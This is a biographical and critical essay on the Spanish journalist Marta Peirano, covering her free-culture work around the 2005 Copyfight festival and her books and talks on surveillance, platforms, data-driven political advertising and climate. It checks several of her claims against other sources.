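# Marta Peirano: a Spanish journalist's work on surveillance, platforms and artificial intelligence

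## Early journalism, free culture and the Copyfight festival of 2005

Marta Peirano (Madrid, 1975) is a Spanish journalist and author who writes about how governments and companies use technology to hold power over people. Her main works are *El pequeño libro rojo del activista en la red* (2015), a privacy handbook; *El enemigo conoce el sistema* (2019), on the companies that dominate the internet; and *Contra el futuro* (2022), on technology and the climate crisis. She gave a TEDx talk on phone data in 2015 and writes a column for the newspaper El País.

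In March 2026 Peirano told El hilo, a podcast from Radio Ambulante Studios, that people often accuse her of being a Luddite. She finds this funny because she has devoted her whole life to technology. Her father was an engineer, her family loved anything technical, and she covered the internet from the start of her career. Very early on she also had close ties to the free-software scene and to hackers, whom she remembers as brilliant people building things to benefit as many others as possible. Because of them, she said, her low opinion of today's digital platforms has not entirely spoiled her view of technology. She was speaking two decades later, but her account fits the surviving material from 2005.

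Peirano's first job was at Ariadna, the technology supplement of the national daily El Mundo, according to Grupo BCC's *Marta Peirano*. HiCue Speakers' *Marta Peirano* places the start of her career when the internet was reaching Spain, which suggests the 1990s. Both firms are speakers' agencies that sell talks, so their outline of her career is more useful than their superlatives. HiCue Speakers claims that Peirano's personal blog, La Petite Claudine, was among the ten most widely read in Spanish for a decade, but gives no ranking or readership figure.

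Peirano also belonged to Elástico, a small collective with its own blog. *COPYFIGHT in Barcelona*, a notice by Pau Alsina from July 2005, lists the other members as José Luis de Vicente, Antonio Córdoba and Nacho (Ignacio) Escolar. Escolar later became the founding director of the newspaper Público and now runs eldiario.es, where Peirano worked from 2015. Córdoba translated *Free Culture*, a book by the American law professor Lawrence Lessig about how large media companies use law and technology to lock up culture. The Chilean edition, *Cultura libre* (Lessig, 2005), credits the translation to both Córdoba and Elástico.

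### Free software, Creative Commons and file sharing

Copyright gives an author, or whoever has bought the author's rights, control over the copying of a work. In Spain the right to exploit a work commercially generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death. The same law covers computer programs, and an ordinary commercial licence lets the buyer run the program and do little else. Free software is software that anyone may run, study, change and share. "Free" refers to these permissions, not the price. The best-known free licence, the GNU General Public License, also requires anyone who distributes a changed version to give its users the same permissions, so a company cannot improve such a program and distribute the result as a closed product. Programmers call this requirement copyleft, a pun on copyright.

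Free culture is the movement to loosen copyright so that people can share and reuse works of every kind. Its main practical tool was the set of ready-made licences for texts, music and images published by Creative Commons, an organisation that Lessig helped to found. Authors who use one keep their copyright but tell the public in advance which uses need no further permission. In Global Voices' *The State of Free Culture in Latin America*, the Chilean blogger Roberto Arancibia said that his licence lets others change and build on his work if they name him, do not sell it and share the result under the same licence. Other versions allow sale or forbid changes. Free software licences, unlike those that ban sale, let anyone charge for copies.

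Spain already had a free culture movement before Elástico organised anything in Barcelona. UNIA arteypensamiento, an arts programme of the International University of Andalusia, sponsored the second Copyleft Forum in Barcelona in April 2004 and the third in Málaga and San Sebastián in 2005. The first had been held in Madrid. In January 2005 the Canadian novelist Cory Doctorow spoke in Madrid at the public presentation of the Spanish Creative Commons licences. In the published talk, *De cómo los derechos de autor deberían cambiar* (Doctorow, 2008), he argues for adapting copyright to new communications technology and asks in the subtitle since when it has been a good idea to let record companies design record players.

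The most publicized dispute was over peer-to-peer (P2P) networks, in which users' computers pass files directly to one another rather than through a central server. Record companies and film studios objected to mass copyright infringement, and developers answered that the programs also carried lawful files. In June 2005, less than three weeks before Copyfight opened, the US Supreme Court ruled in the Grokster case that a company that distributes such software to promote infringement is liable when its users infringe.

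In Spain, users could get opposite answers about whether downloading a song was legal. In 2003 a police unit told the press that it could pursue downloaders only if they sought to make money. In April 2005 an official of SGAE, the Spanish society that collects royalties for authors and composers, said on television that exchanging files over P2P networks was illegal.

### Copyfight, 15–17 July 2005

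Elástico organised Copyfight with Óscar Abril Ascaso, a curator of Barcelona's Sónar music festival, at the Centre de Cultura Contemporània de Barcelona (CCCB). *La lucha por el derecho a la copia* (2005), a post on a Spanish legal blog written during the event, interprets the name as a legal fight for the right to copy, or for a precise definition of that right's content and limits.

The organisers opened their announcement, which Alsina reproduced, by saying that if intellectual property had always existed, humanity would never have known the epic of Gilgamesh, the Iliad, the Odyssey, the Popol Vuh or the Bible. They argued that file-sharing networks, Creative Commons and free software had together made it necessary to revise a system that had regulated culture for three hundred years, and they called that system's crisis "unstoppable".

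The opening claim is stronger than the argument needs. Works such as the Iliad grew out of long retelling by people who asked nobody's permission, and a law against retelling would have hindered them. But copyright expires, and it protects a particular text more firmly than a story, so "never" goes too far. The examples support the more modest claim that much of culture comes from reworking what others have made, and that each extension of copyright makes that harder.

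*Creative Commons festival in Spain* (2005), published by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, includes a second passage by the organisers. This one is less sweeping and describes the dispute more usefully. Everybody wants to protect culture, the organisers wrote, "but from whom? From the artists? From the consumers?" They saw companies in conflict with their own customers, and royalty societies with their own artists.

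Spanish practitioners spoke alongside famous foreigners. Besides Lessig and Doctorow, the speakers included John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist who wrote the Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace, and Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia. Two American groups also took part: Downhill Battle, which campaigned against the record industry, and Illegal Art, which showed works that conflicted with existing law. Somos Libres' *Copyfight y cultura libre en Barcelona España* reproduces the programme, which also lists David Bravo, a lawyer from Seville, speaking on the ten most famous lies about piracy.

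EDRi described what several of the others planned to talk about:

- Pablo Soto, a musician who had written two of the most popular P2P programs, on file sharing as promotion for musicians.
- Amador Fernández-Savater, a publisher, on how to sell books that readers may freely photocopy.
- Jota, the singer of the band Los Planetas, and Bea, the guitarist of Nosoträsh, on where musicians' money really comes from.
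- Bram de Jong, an audio programmer, on a database of free sounds at Pompeu Fabra University.
- Jesús González Barahona, of the Linux users' association Hispalinux, on why free software matters.

Admission was free. Three workshops introduced free programs for making art. The Barcelona collective Platoniq ran a space for downloading music, and the organisers promised that visitors could legally copy, remix and redistribute everything in it. Nine lawyers and other specialists each gave an hour to answer questions about authors' rights and licences. This may have been the most practical thing on offer, because public advice on downloading was so contradictory. Elástico also put together an online library of texts on the subject.

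#### Lessig's argument

Lessig spoke on the evening of Saturday 16 July. In an interview a week earlier, which Somos Libres' *Lessig* reproduces, he said he supported copyright as an essential part of the creative industry. He wanted legislators, not judges, to find and remove the parts of the law that hinder creativity without serving any need.

Lessig's main argument, as Poynter's *Is Copyright Limiting Culture?* reported it from Barcelona, was about what counts as a copy. Reading a printed book, lending it to a friend or selling it second-hand makes no copy, so copyright law hardly applies. On a computer, opening a file or sending it to somebody does make a copy. Even if the law has hardly changed, it now covers uses that it didn't cover before, and each of them may need a licence. "We have gone from a free culture to a permission culture," Lessig said. His example was a video by the group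 Atmo that made George Bush and Tony Blair appear to sing a love duet, which Lessig thought nobody could produce legally.

In *Hoping for the Truth*, a report for the Austrian art magazine springerin, the journalist Mariann Unterluggauer (2005) recorded two more of his cases. The writer J.D. Lasica had asked film companies for permission to use short clips in a home video he planned to make with his son. Universal Studios wanted 900 dollars for every 15 seconds, or 2,340 dollars for 39 seconds, although only the family would see the result. The other case involved a student who had built a search engine for his college's internal network. The Recording Industry Association of America sued him for 15 million dollars. He had a good chance of winning but could not afford the trial, so he settled by paying his entire savings of 12,000 dollars.

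Both stories are American, and Spanish courts worked under different rules, but the stories illustrate a wider point. A right to use something is worth little to a person who cannot pay to defend it in court. Lessig told the audience that their task was to persuade the world of "something it already believes", namely that many of these restrictions make no sense and no longer protect authors.

#### The missing opponents

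Unterluggauer was not impressed by the event. Nobody from the other side spoke, she wrote, probably because nobody had invited them, and Lessig called it a gathering among friends. Artists took the microphone to say they had not gone into art for the money. Doctorow had announced a talk on how he made a living by giving away his novels, but he spoke mostly about databases and industry plans to control television on mobile devices. When an audience member asked how he earned his living, he answered briefly with statistics.

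The remark about invitations is a guess, but other evidence supports Unterluggauer on the absence of opponents. Alsina's list of speakers contains no royalty society, record company or film studio, and Poynter reported that all the speakers took the same view of current copyright law. The organisers had said beforehand that Copyfight would help inform "cultural producers and consumers", which did not require them to include the record industry, but they had also promised areas for debate. A songwriter who depended on royalties and wanted to know what would replace them would have heard several people describe how they supported themselves, but nobody defend the royalty system.

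Unterluggauer also complained, less fairly, that Elástico had never before figured in the discussion of digital rights, in Spain or anywhere else. In the run-up to the festival, the collective's blog had published a series introducing English-speaking activists to Spanish readers, which Global Voices thought excellent, and one of the collective's members had translated Lessig's book. Global Voices valued Copyfight mainly for connecting reformers who wrote in English with those who wrote in Spanish. But many of the leading Latin American advocates could not come, some of them because they were at a conference on blogs held at the same time in Mexico City.

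Monoskop's *Copyfight*, an entry in a wiki on art and media, records further events under the same name between December 2005 and March 2006.

The opponents were record companies, film studios and the laws that favoured them. The organisers' announcement describes the internet as a way to weaken their control. It does not mention the danger that a few companies might come to own the places where people share, which is the subject of Peirano's later books.

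### ADN and *El rival de Prometeo*

Peirano's next known post was at ADN, a free daily that the publishing group Planeta launched in March 2006. Her biographies differ on her role there. CCCB Lab's *Marta Peirano* describes her as "a founder of the daily ADN". CCCB's *Marta Peirano*, from the same institution, lists her as ADN's head of culture, as does *Marta Peirano* from LABoral, an art centre in Gijón. HiCue Speakers gives her both titles.

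The staff box that ADN (2007) printed on 14 May 2007 listed Albert Montagut as director, along with a deputy director, two assistant directors, six chief editors and six section heads, but not Peirano. The list does not show who founded the paper fourteen months earlier, and she could have held a post there before or after that day, but her absence makes it less likely that she had a senior role in the print newsroom.

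The website is a better candidate. Parra Valcarce (2009) explains in *El cierre de adn.es*, a journal article on the site's closure, that the paper at first had only a digital replica of its printed pages. In February 2007 the journalist Juan Varela announced a new project, which became adn.es, a news site with its own staff. It opened that July, although Parra Valcarce's abstract puts the launch in September. Peirano worked in this newsroom. The most likely explanation of the two titles is that she joined the team that started adn.es and ran its culture coverage, and that later biographies shortened "adn.es" to "ADN". No document from 2006 or 2007 directly confirms this, and the claim that she was a founder is the weaker of the two.

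Parra Valcarce regards adn.es as one of the leading Spanish examples of participatory journalism, in which readers help to produce and judge the news. Planeta announced the site's closure on 8 January 2009, and about forty people lost their jobs.

Peirano's book *El rival de Prometeo* came out the same year. It is about automata, machines that imitate the movements of living things, and Grupo BCC translates its subtitle as "Lives of Illustrious Automata". The title recalls Voltaire, who called Jacques de Vaucanson a rival of Prometheus. Vaucanson built a mechanical duck and a mechanical flute player in the eighteenth century.

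## Privacy activism, eldiario.es and the 2015 talk on phone data

Peirano's work turned from copyright to surveillance while she was living in Berlin, before she returned to Spain in 2015. According to HiCue Speakers, she founded two groups there, Hacks/Hackers Berlin and CryptoParty Berlin. The first was a series of talks where journalists and programmers looked for new ways of reporting. At the second, people taught one another to encrypt their messages. Hay Festival (2022) lists her as a co-founder of both, which is probably more accurate because the groups relied on volunteers. Grupo BCC also credits her with *The CryptoParty Handbook*, but she wrote it with many other people in 2012.

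Peirano's move from copyright to privacy was smaller than it looks, because Lessig's point at Copyfight about digital copies has a parallel in privacy. Chatting with someone or looking something up in a reference book once left no trace, but online, both leave a record on somebody else's computer.

### What Snowden disclosed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists secret documents about the agency's programmes. One programme, Prism, collected emails, photos, searches and files from the large internet companies. Microsoft had joined in 2007, followed by Yahoo, Google, Facebook and, in 2012, Apple. Other documents showed that Verizon was handing over metadata about its customers' calls, such as who called whom, when and where, but not what was said. The CCCB, which had hosted Copyfight, later published a digital self-defence handbook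 that describes the NSA's approach as gathering the whole haystack. The handbook expresses bitterness that technologies once offered as instruments of liberation had made such control possible.

In *El pequeño Libro Rojo del activista en la Red* (2015), Peirano repeats the claim in the first press reports on Prism that technology companies had opened their servers to the NSA. The companies denied it. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog, described a narrower procedure in which officials sent a company a particular identifier, such as an email address, and the company had to hand over the messages to and from it. Peirano's point about who had reason to worry is better supported. President Obama assured Americans that the internet programme did not apply to them, but this assurance did not cover the 80% of users who, by her figure, lived outside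 the United States.

### eldiario.es

Peirano joined eldiario.es in 2015, according to CCCB Lab, and became its head of culture and technology. Rodrigo Petronio, a Brazilian reviewer of her work, says she founded the culture section. She was later deputy to the editor. CCCB Lab and HiCue Speakers, in biographies written after her 2019 book appeared, date that job to "the last two years", which suggests she started it in 2017 or 2018. Eurozine also lists her as deputy to the editor in a note accompanying her article on the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal.

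Peirano and Escolar, the paper's founding editor, had both belonged to the Elástico collective. None of these biographies describes the newspaper as a continuation of Elástico, so the link seems to be personal.

### *El pequeño libro rojo del activista en la red*

The privacy handbook came out in the year Peirano joined the paper. Its subtitle describes it as an introduction to cryptography for newsrooms, whistleblowers, activists, dissidents and "human beings in general". She wrote parts of it earlier. In one passage, she says that an arrest following a March 2013 cyberattack had happened a few weeks before.

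Snowden wrote the foreword, dated December 2014. He argues that any government can now afford to record the metadata of every communication in its country and use it to map who is in contact with whom. That exposes a journalist's sources even if nobody reads their messages. He expects journalists to take precautions before the first contact with a source, just as doctors should change gloves without a patient having to remind them.

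The book opens with two stories that illustrate the same point. In one, Snowden wrote anonymously to the American journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012 and asked for his public key, which Snowden needed to send him encrypted mail. Greenwald did not know what a public key was. Snowden sent him a tutorial, then a video for beginners, and gave up after a month. Greenwald got Snowden's story only because the film-maker Laura Poitras already knew how to encrypt.

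The second story, which ended worse, is about the British director Sean McAllister, who was filming opponents of Bashar al-Assad in Damascus in autumn 2011. A 25-year-old dissident who used the name Kardokh noticed that McAllister made calls and sent texts without any protection. Security agents then arrested McAllister and took his computer, his phone and interviews in which people showed their faces. Kardokh fled to Lebanon. Another activist, Omar al-Baroudi, appeared in the footage and, Peirano writes, "had less luck". Channel 4, which was funding the film, said McAllister had taken steps to protect the material. Peirano puts much of the blame on a profession that trains reporters to write headlines for Twitter and teaches them nothing about security.

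#### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

Peirano's manual covers passwords, encrypted email, anonymous browsing and deleting searches. The best-known tool in it is PGP, a program for encrypting email. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a linked private key, which the owner keeps secret and uses to decrypt it. A company that carries the message can therefore store it but cannot read it.

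The company can still see where the message is going. Snowden warns in the foreword that many tools protect content well but leave metadata exposed, so the subject line of an encrypted email can still be readable. Other tools protect some of this metadata. Tor, for instance, passes web traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, each of which can identify only its neighbours in the chain.

| Precaution | What it hides | What stays visible |
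|---|---|---|
| Encrypting email with PGP | The text of the message | Sender, recipient, time and usually the subject line |
| Browsing through Tor | The user's address from the website, and the website from the internet provider | The fact that the person uses Tor, and anything they reveal by logging in |
| Leaving the phone at home | Where the owner goes | Records from the phones of everyone else present |

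Poitras left her phone at home, stopped discussing delicate matters by email, and kept sensitive material on a computer with no network card.

Peirano insists on free software for all this. She compares a closed program to an organic farm behind barbed wire, where customers can't check whether the owner is telling the truth about the vegetables. Her example is Cryptocat, a free program for encrypted chat. In 2013 the security expert Steve Thomas found that it generated keys that were too short, and he wrote a tool that could crack a conversation in two hours. Peirano takes this as proof that the model works, because the open code let an outsider find the fault and the programmer correct it. That is fair, but someone still has to examine the code in time, and in this case seven months of supposedly private conversations had already been exposed.

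#### Claims that need correcting

Some of the book's most striking details are wrong or doubtful. Peirano writes that the retailer Target can tell from purchases that a teenager is pregnant before the girl knows. In the New York Times article she cites, by Charles Duhigg, it was the girl's father who did not know. She also quotes the article on Jenny Ward, a shopper with an 87% chance of being pregnant, without mentioning that Duhigg invented Ward as an illustration.

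Peirano says the NSA's data centre in Utah has a capacity of one yottabyte, or 1,000 zettabytes. Just before that, she cites a forecast that the large data centres would handle 1.3 zettabytes within three years. One building would then hold more than 700 times as much, which is not credible. She also says, without naming a source, that 98% of people use passwords like "1234" or "admin".

These errors all exaggerate how powerful the watchers are or how careless people are about being watched. They do not affect the practical advice, but they make the numbers an unreliable guide to how much danger a reader is in.

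### The TEDx talk: "¿Por qué me vigilan, si no soy nadie?"

The title of Peirano's 2015 talk means "Why do they watch me if I'm nobody?" In it, she described the information that others hold about people because of their phones. According to Grupo BCC's summary, she also drew a comparison with the Stasi, the East German secret police, and warned that the next authoritarian regime could exploit the data. The talk had over four million views on YouTube by 2022, according to Hay Festival, though an undated Hay Festival page written after her 2019 book gives over two million.

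A mobile network has to keep track of which mast a phone is near so that calls can reach it. Switching off GPS does not stop this. The phone company can log the mast and time of each call, text and data connection, creating a rough record of the owner's movements.

Malte Spitz, a German Green politician, obtained the data that Deutsche Telekom held about his own phone use. The summaries of Peirano's talk do not mention him, but his case illustrates what she was describing. Telephone companies in Europe then had to store such data for between six months and two years, as Spitz explains in a transcript published by DigitalCast. After several unanswered requests and a lawsuit, he received 35,830 lines covering half a year, according to the summary of his talk *Your phone company is watching* (2012), an average of about one line every seven minutes.

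Research on phone records supports Peirano's main point about what metadata can reveal. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) examined fifteen months of location data on 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them, so deleting names does little to protect people. Jonathan Mayer and colleagues (2016) collected call and text records from more than 800 volunteers and inferred from the numbers dialled that one had a heart condition and another owned a semi-automatic rifle. These two cases were hand-picked, however, and such inferences can be wrong, since somebody who phones a clinic may be calling for a relative.

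#### Why a "nobody" might matter

People who say they have nothing to hide usually mean that nobody would bother to look. In the magazine Nueva Sociedad, Lucas Domínguez Rubio counts Peirano, Greenwald and the law professor Daniel Solove among writers whose replies to this remark had become a genre.

Peirano's first reply is that machines record everyone, so no one has to choose a target. This is true of data collection, but a "nobody" is right to feel safer from deliberate tracking. Swantje Lange, speaking about research on firms that locate phones through weaknesses in the telephone network, said in Citizen Lab's *Spying Via Your Mobile Phone* (2026) that the targets are mainly people like journalists, politicians and opposition figures.

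But ordinary people know some of those targets. The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2024) points out that apps ask for a user's contacts because each person is a way to reach the others, and that everyone also has a voice and a vote that somebody would like to influence. A colleague said that Al-Baroudi's number was in McAllister's phone. Pointing to the other people a phone can expose seems a better answer to "I have nothing to hide" than any claim about the phone owner's own secrets.

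The comparison with the Stasi holds for the amount of data stored, but less well for the experience of being watched. Peirano writes in the handbook that the Stasi archive held 111 kilometres of files, and that governments and internet companies now store more on each person than the Stasi had on dissidents. In *Überwachen in Demokratien und in Diktaturen* (2015), a speech in New York, Thomas Krüger recalled that when he helped found a Social Democratic party in East Germany in October 1989, the hardest task was finding a big enough room without the Stasi in it. Spaniards founding a party in 2015 did not have this problem.

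Peirano warns about the day when that changes, because a new government would inherit the old one's records. How much it inherits depends on how long companies keep them. Under the rules Spitz described, it would get up to two years of phone data, which is enough to find most of the people who had organised against it. Laws that require early deletion would reduce the danger, even if the police kept the same powers.

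### Do people behave differently when watched?

In the talk, Peirano also said that we behave differently when we know we are being watched. There is some evidence for this. In 2016, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney measured a drop in page views for 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism after Snowden's disclosures, which Tijmen Schep reported in his 2017 talk *Social Cooling*. We cannot tell from page views who stayed away or why, but a fall at that time would be expected if some readers had become afraid of looking suspicious.

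The effect depends on people noticing the surveillance. Adolfo Moreno (2019), interviewing Peirano for the magazine La Marea, asked whether awareness was the first step or whether it was better to look away and avoid paranoia. She compared the situation to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know when a guard is looking, but added that platforms work hard to make their surveillance seem trivial and that people are content with it. If so, most users have little reason to censor themselves, and the panopticon is a poor model for ordinary Facebook use, though it fits a protester in Damascus much better. In a later interview, *The Age of the Algorithms*, Peirano linked constant digital surveillance to anxiety, isolation and burn-out. The fall in Wikipedia reading is not evidence for that broader claim.

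### What individuals cannot fix

One objection to a handbook of encryption is that it leaves users to solve a problem that companies and governments created. PGP does not change a business that depends on personal data, or a law that requires telephone companies to keep records. It also fails when the other person is careless. In *Hacia una privacidad colectiva* (2020), Fernández Barbudo argues for treating privacy as collective. McAllister's case supports this, because his sources had encrypted their mail but he had not protected his phone.

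In 2015, Peirano wrote that the only way to protect users' data is not to have them, and she admitted that the big internet companies depend on having them. As one remedy, the book explains how users can use European data protection law to make Facebook send them their own files.

Courts and legislatures have also limited surveillance in ways that software could not. In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive behind the phone data storage that Spitz had opposed, and in June 2015 the US Congress voted to end the NSA's bulk collection of call records. Neither change would have helped a reporter about to meet a source, who still needed the manual.

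By 2019 Peirano put politics before privacy tools. When Moreno asked what an ordinary citizen could do, she recommended no tools and said that people, whatever apps they use, should demand that governments secure sovereignty over infrastructure and enforce data protection law, above all against cameras connected to facial recognition. Asked what she would do first if she were European commissioner for industry, she said she would help European companies or rural cooperatives lay fibre-optic cable in places that had none.

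## The books on platforms and climate, 2019 and 2022

*El enemigo conoce el sistema* came out in 2019, four years after Peirano's privacy handbook, which she had written mainly for people with something specific to protect, such as a source. The new book is about everyone who carries a phone and the companies that own what the phone connects to. Petronio lists its seven chapters: addiction, infrastructure, surveillance, algorithms, revolution, the business model and manipulation.

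### The title

"The enemy knows the system" is a maxim of Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory. It means that people who design ciphers should assume an opponent will learn exactly how the method works, and make sure messages stay safe as long as the key stays secret. PGP, the email program in Peirano's handbook, follows this rule. Anyone can read its code, but knowing the code does not help them read other people's mail.

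Petronio points out that Peirano changes the meaning of Shannon's phrase. Her enemy is whoever builds the system and keeps the keys from its users. The publisher's summary of *El enemigo conoce el sistema* adds that "we" do not know the system. Unlike Shannon's users, who understand their cipher and hide only the key, Peirano's have handed over their secrets and know almost nothing about how the system works.

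### Infrastructure

The book opens with addiction, but its argument is easier to follow if we start with the internet's cables. Martínez Rosella (2021), reviewing the book for the Spanish philosophy journal SCIO, describes Peirano's comparison between networks and cities. Autocrats built cities such as Moscow and Tokyo outward from a single centre, while trading cities grew differently. Peirano thinks the internet is centralised like the autocrats' cities. Her example is Fairfax County in Virginia, which supposedly handles 70% of the world's internet traffic.

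That figure can't be right, because most internet traffic is video, which companies such as Netflix and Google send from servers close to the viewer. But Northern Virginia does have the world's largest cluster of data centres, which is enough to support Peirano's point.

Peirano told La Marea in 2019 that Amazon's shop was a cover for its real business, Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers and storage. She said it hosted 46% of the Western world. The research firm Gartner put Amazon's share at about 48% for 2018, but only of worldwide spending on rented basic computing infrastructure. Calling the shop a cover is also too strong. Retail brought in most of Amazon's revenue, although Amazon Web Services earned more than half of its operating profit that year.

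Peirano blames marketing language for hiding this infrastructure. The data sit in buildings that somebody owns, but people who hear "the cloud" imagine them floating in the air. She also said that the infrastructure exists for control and record-keeping, not efficiency. That goes too far, since an email's route depends mostly on contracts between network operators, and the cheapest route is often not the shortest.

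### Attention and addiction

Companies that make their money from advertising need people to keep looking. Peirano explains their methods with the Skinner box, a cage in which the psychologist B.F. Skinner trained rats and pigeons to press a lever or peck a disc for food. The animals kept going longest when the food came unpredictably. Refreshing a feed is similar, because most posts are dull but the next one may be good. Notifications bring people back, and endless feeds and episodes that play automatically remove the points where they might have stopped. Martínez Rosella reports that the book also compares these methods to the flavour engineering that made processed food hard to stop eating.

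Whether this amounts to addiction depends partly on how the word is defined. The World Health Organization's current classification of diseases includes gambling and gaming disorders but no disorder of phone or social media use. The best evidence that people lose some control is *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song with about 2,000 American phone users. Participants who were paid to use social media less kept using their phones less after the payments ended, which suggests habit. Others were given a tool for limiting their own screen time and used it to cut back. The economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

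This supports Peirano's argument about the design of the apps, because people spend a lot of time on them that they would rather not spend. But lack of self-control explains less than a third of the use, and an average is a poor guide to the few people whose use does serious damage.

Her figure for the harm has much weaker support. According to Martínez Rosella, the book includes the claim that the human attention span fell from twelve seconds in 2000 to eight, less than a fish's. Microsoft's Canadian advertising arm spread these numbers in a 2015 report and credited them to the website Statistic Brain. The BBC looked for the research behind them in 2017 and found none.

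### Data

Peirano told La Marea that addiction was only a tool and that the platforms were built to extract data. Her clearest example is Google, which offered free searches and used the data to improve its results, then found that the same data made advertising more precise. It went on to offer free maps, storage and email. In return, according to the book, the large technology companies obtained the location of 80% of the world's smartphones. She calls this exchange "digital feudalism", because people live on the companies' land and hand over what they produce there.

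The 80% is roughly the share of phones that run Android, the operating system Google develops. The companies' actual reach is smaller, since some owners turn location services off and most Android phones in China run without Google's apps. The book also counts microphones among the ways companies collect information. Phones and smart speakers listen for spoken commands, but little evidence supports the popular belief that apps secretly record conversations to choose advertisements. Researchers at Northeastern University examined more than 17,000 Android apps in 2018 and found none that did this, though a few were sending recordings of the screen to other companies.

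Peirano describes data brokers (firms that trade in personal information) and marketing companies that sell people's location data to political consultancies. Governments can also obtain this data by buying it or demanding access.

### Palantir and the US border

Peirano says the American company Palantir built the US government's "great spying machine". Its software joins databases that an agency already has, such as immigration files, traffic records and bank transactions, so staff can search them together. The host of El hilo pointed out in 2026 that Palantir does not itself gather or sell the data. When La Marea's interviewer told Peirano in 2019 that it did both, she did not correct him.

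According to El hilo's host, the 2019 book also says that Palantir's platform helped the government deport migrants more efficiently, and that motion sensors developed for the Vietnam War were reused on the border with Mexico. The book also says that Microsoft workers protested that the government was using the company's cloud service, Azure, to separate families.

The record supports the account of Palantir. *Peter Thiel's Palantir Is Powering Trump's Immigration Agenda* (Morris, 2017) describes a system that the company developed for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, under a $41 million contract from 2014 to help agents identify people who were in the country illegally. Mijente's *5 Things You Should Know to Fight Against Palantir* (2025) links the company to workplace raids in Mississippi in 2019 and to the targeting of sponsors and relatives of children who had crossed the border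 alone. It also cites a newer ICE contract worth $30 million. Mijente is a partisan source because it campaigns against Palantir.

The Microsoft example needs more care, because the employees' protest does not show that Azure was used to separate families. In June 2018 employees asked the company to cancel its contract with ICE. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied that the contract covered email, calendars and documents and had nothing to do with separating families. The workers had reason to be suspicious, because a few months earlier Microsoft had advertised that its cloud could help ICE with facial recognition.

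### Cambridge Analytica and political advertising

Peirano turns last from selling products to winning elections. In 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former research director at the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, revealed that the firm had taken Facebook users' data without their consent. Donald Trump's digital team had hired the firm for the 2016 campaign. *How Political Campaigns Are Messing With Your Mind*, in The New Republic, reports that as many as 87 million users were affected. Only about 270,000 people had installed the personality quiz that collected the data, and nearly all the others were friends of someone who had.

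The firm sorted voters by personality and wrote messages to suit each type. The MIT Press Reader's *How Data-Fueled Neurotargeting Could Kill Democracy* describes how the firm looked for people with neurotic personalities and tested different frightening messages on them to see which worked best.

In her article on the scandal, which Eurozine summarises, Peirano compares this kind of marketing with electoral hacking. Both target the weakest point, whether a susceptible person or a voting machine in a swing state. The comparison explains how a campaign chooses where to spend its money, but it is misleading about power, because a hacker can change the count directly while an advertiser still has to persuade a person.

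Persuading people is hard. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom people chose in a general election was zero. They found a few exceptions, including campaigns that had spent unusually heavily on identifying persuadable voters. Few of the experiments tested online advertising, but Alexander Coppock and colleagues (2020) tested 49 political advertisements on about 34,000 people and also found very small effects, whoever was watching.

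Targeting can help somewhat. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) matched messages on policy issues to people's characteristics. In one study, this was on average at least 70% more persuasive than other strategies. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of two issues, and matching on more than one characteristic added nothing. A detailed psychological profile would then help little more than knowing somebody's party or age.

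In *Data campaigning*, Baldwin-Philippi (2019) found the same gap between what scholars can show and what journalists and campaign staff say about data as an all-powerful weapon. *Towards a holistic perspective on personal data and the data-driven election paradigm*, an article in the same journal, says that whether data-driven campaigning works depends on turnout, medium, audience and electoral system.

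Trump won in 2016 by fewer than 80,000 votes across three states, so even a tiny effect there could have mattered. But that applies to any other influence on voters in those states, and nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica's messages moved that many people. Trump lost in 2020, after the firm had closed, although he received about 11 million more votes than in 2016.

Another part of the chapter on manipulation doesn't depend on any of this. Peirano distinguishes propaganda, which uses the media in dubious ways to convince people, from disinformation, which invents a message to frighten and confuse them. Petronio notes that she sees WhatsApp and secret groups as the next frontier. A party's rivals can answer a false claim on a poster, but they may never learn of one made in a private group. This is a good reason to make campaigns publish their advertisements, even if most of the advertisements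 fail.

### Peirano and Zuboff

The CCCB describes *El enemigo conoce el sistema* as an essay on surveillance capitalism, the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term for making money by collecting data on behaviour to predict and influence it. Zuboff's book on the subject also came out in English in 2019. In her account, Google discovered that it held more data about its users than it needed to improve its search engine, and that it could turn the surplus into predictions to sell to advertisers. Companies then learned to steer people so that the predictions came true.

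Peirano tells much the same story about Google as Zuboff, but gives more space to cables, data centres and armies. Zuboff worries mainly that companies take away people's freedom to decide their own future. Peirano worries more about what a government could do with the machinery, which is why Palantir matters so much to her.

Both depend on the idea that the companies are good at influencing people. Cory Doctorow, who had spoken at Copyfight in 2005, objected to this in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). He thought Zuboff had taken the companies' sales talk too seriously and that their power really came from monopoly. The research on political advertising favours Doctorow's view. It makes Peirano's chapter on manipulation look weaker but does not undermine her chapter on infrastructure.

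### From surveillance to climate

In the interview with La Marea, Peirano called *El enemigo conoce el sistema* a book about climate change. She said the surveillance apparatus was being built in anticipation of the climate crisis, which would force huge numbers of people to move and make borders fluid. Whoever owned the apparatus, she said, could watch the migrants and manage scarce resources such as water.

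Her own history of the technology points to motives other than preparing for a warmer planet. Palantir grew out of the attacks of September 2001, the border sensors came from the Vietnam War, and Google wanted to sell advertising. The danger remains, though, because a system for finding migrants will also find climate migrants.

*Contra el futuro* (2022) takes up this subject. Its subtitle refers to "citizen resistance to climate feudalism", a term that Hay Festival's *Against climate feudalism* (2023) credits to Peirano. She means a future in which a few owners of technology control the response to climate change, and everyone else depends on them as peasants once depended on a lord for land. The book's summary for English-speaking readers links it to the earlier book by arguing that the great technologies of our time cannot manage the climate because companies designed them to manage people.

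#### The stories Peirano rejects

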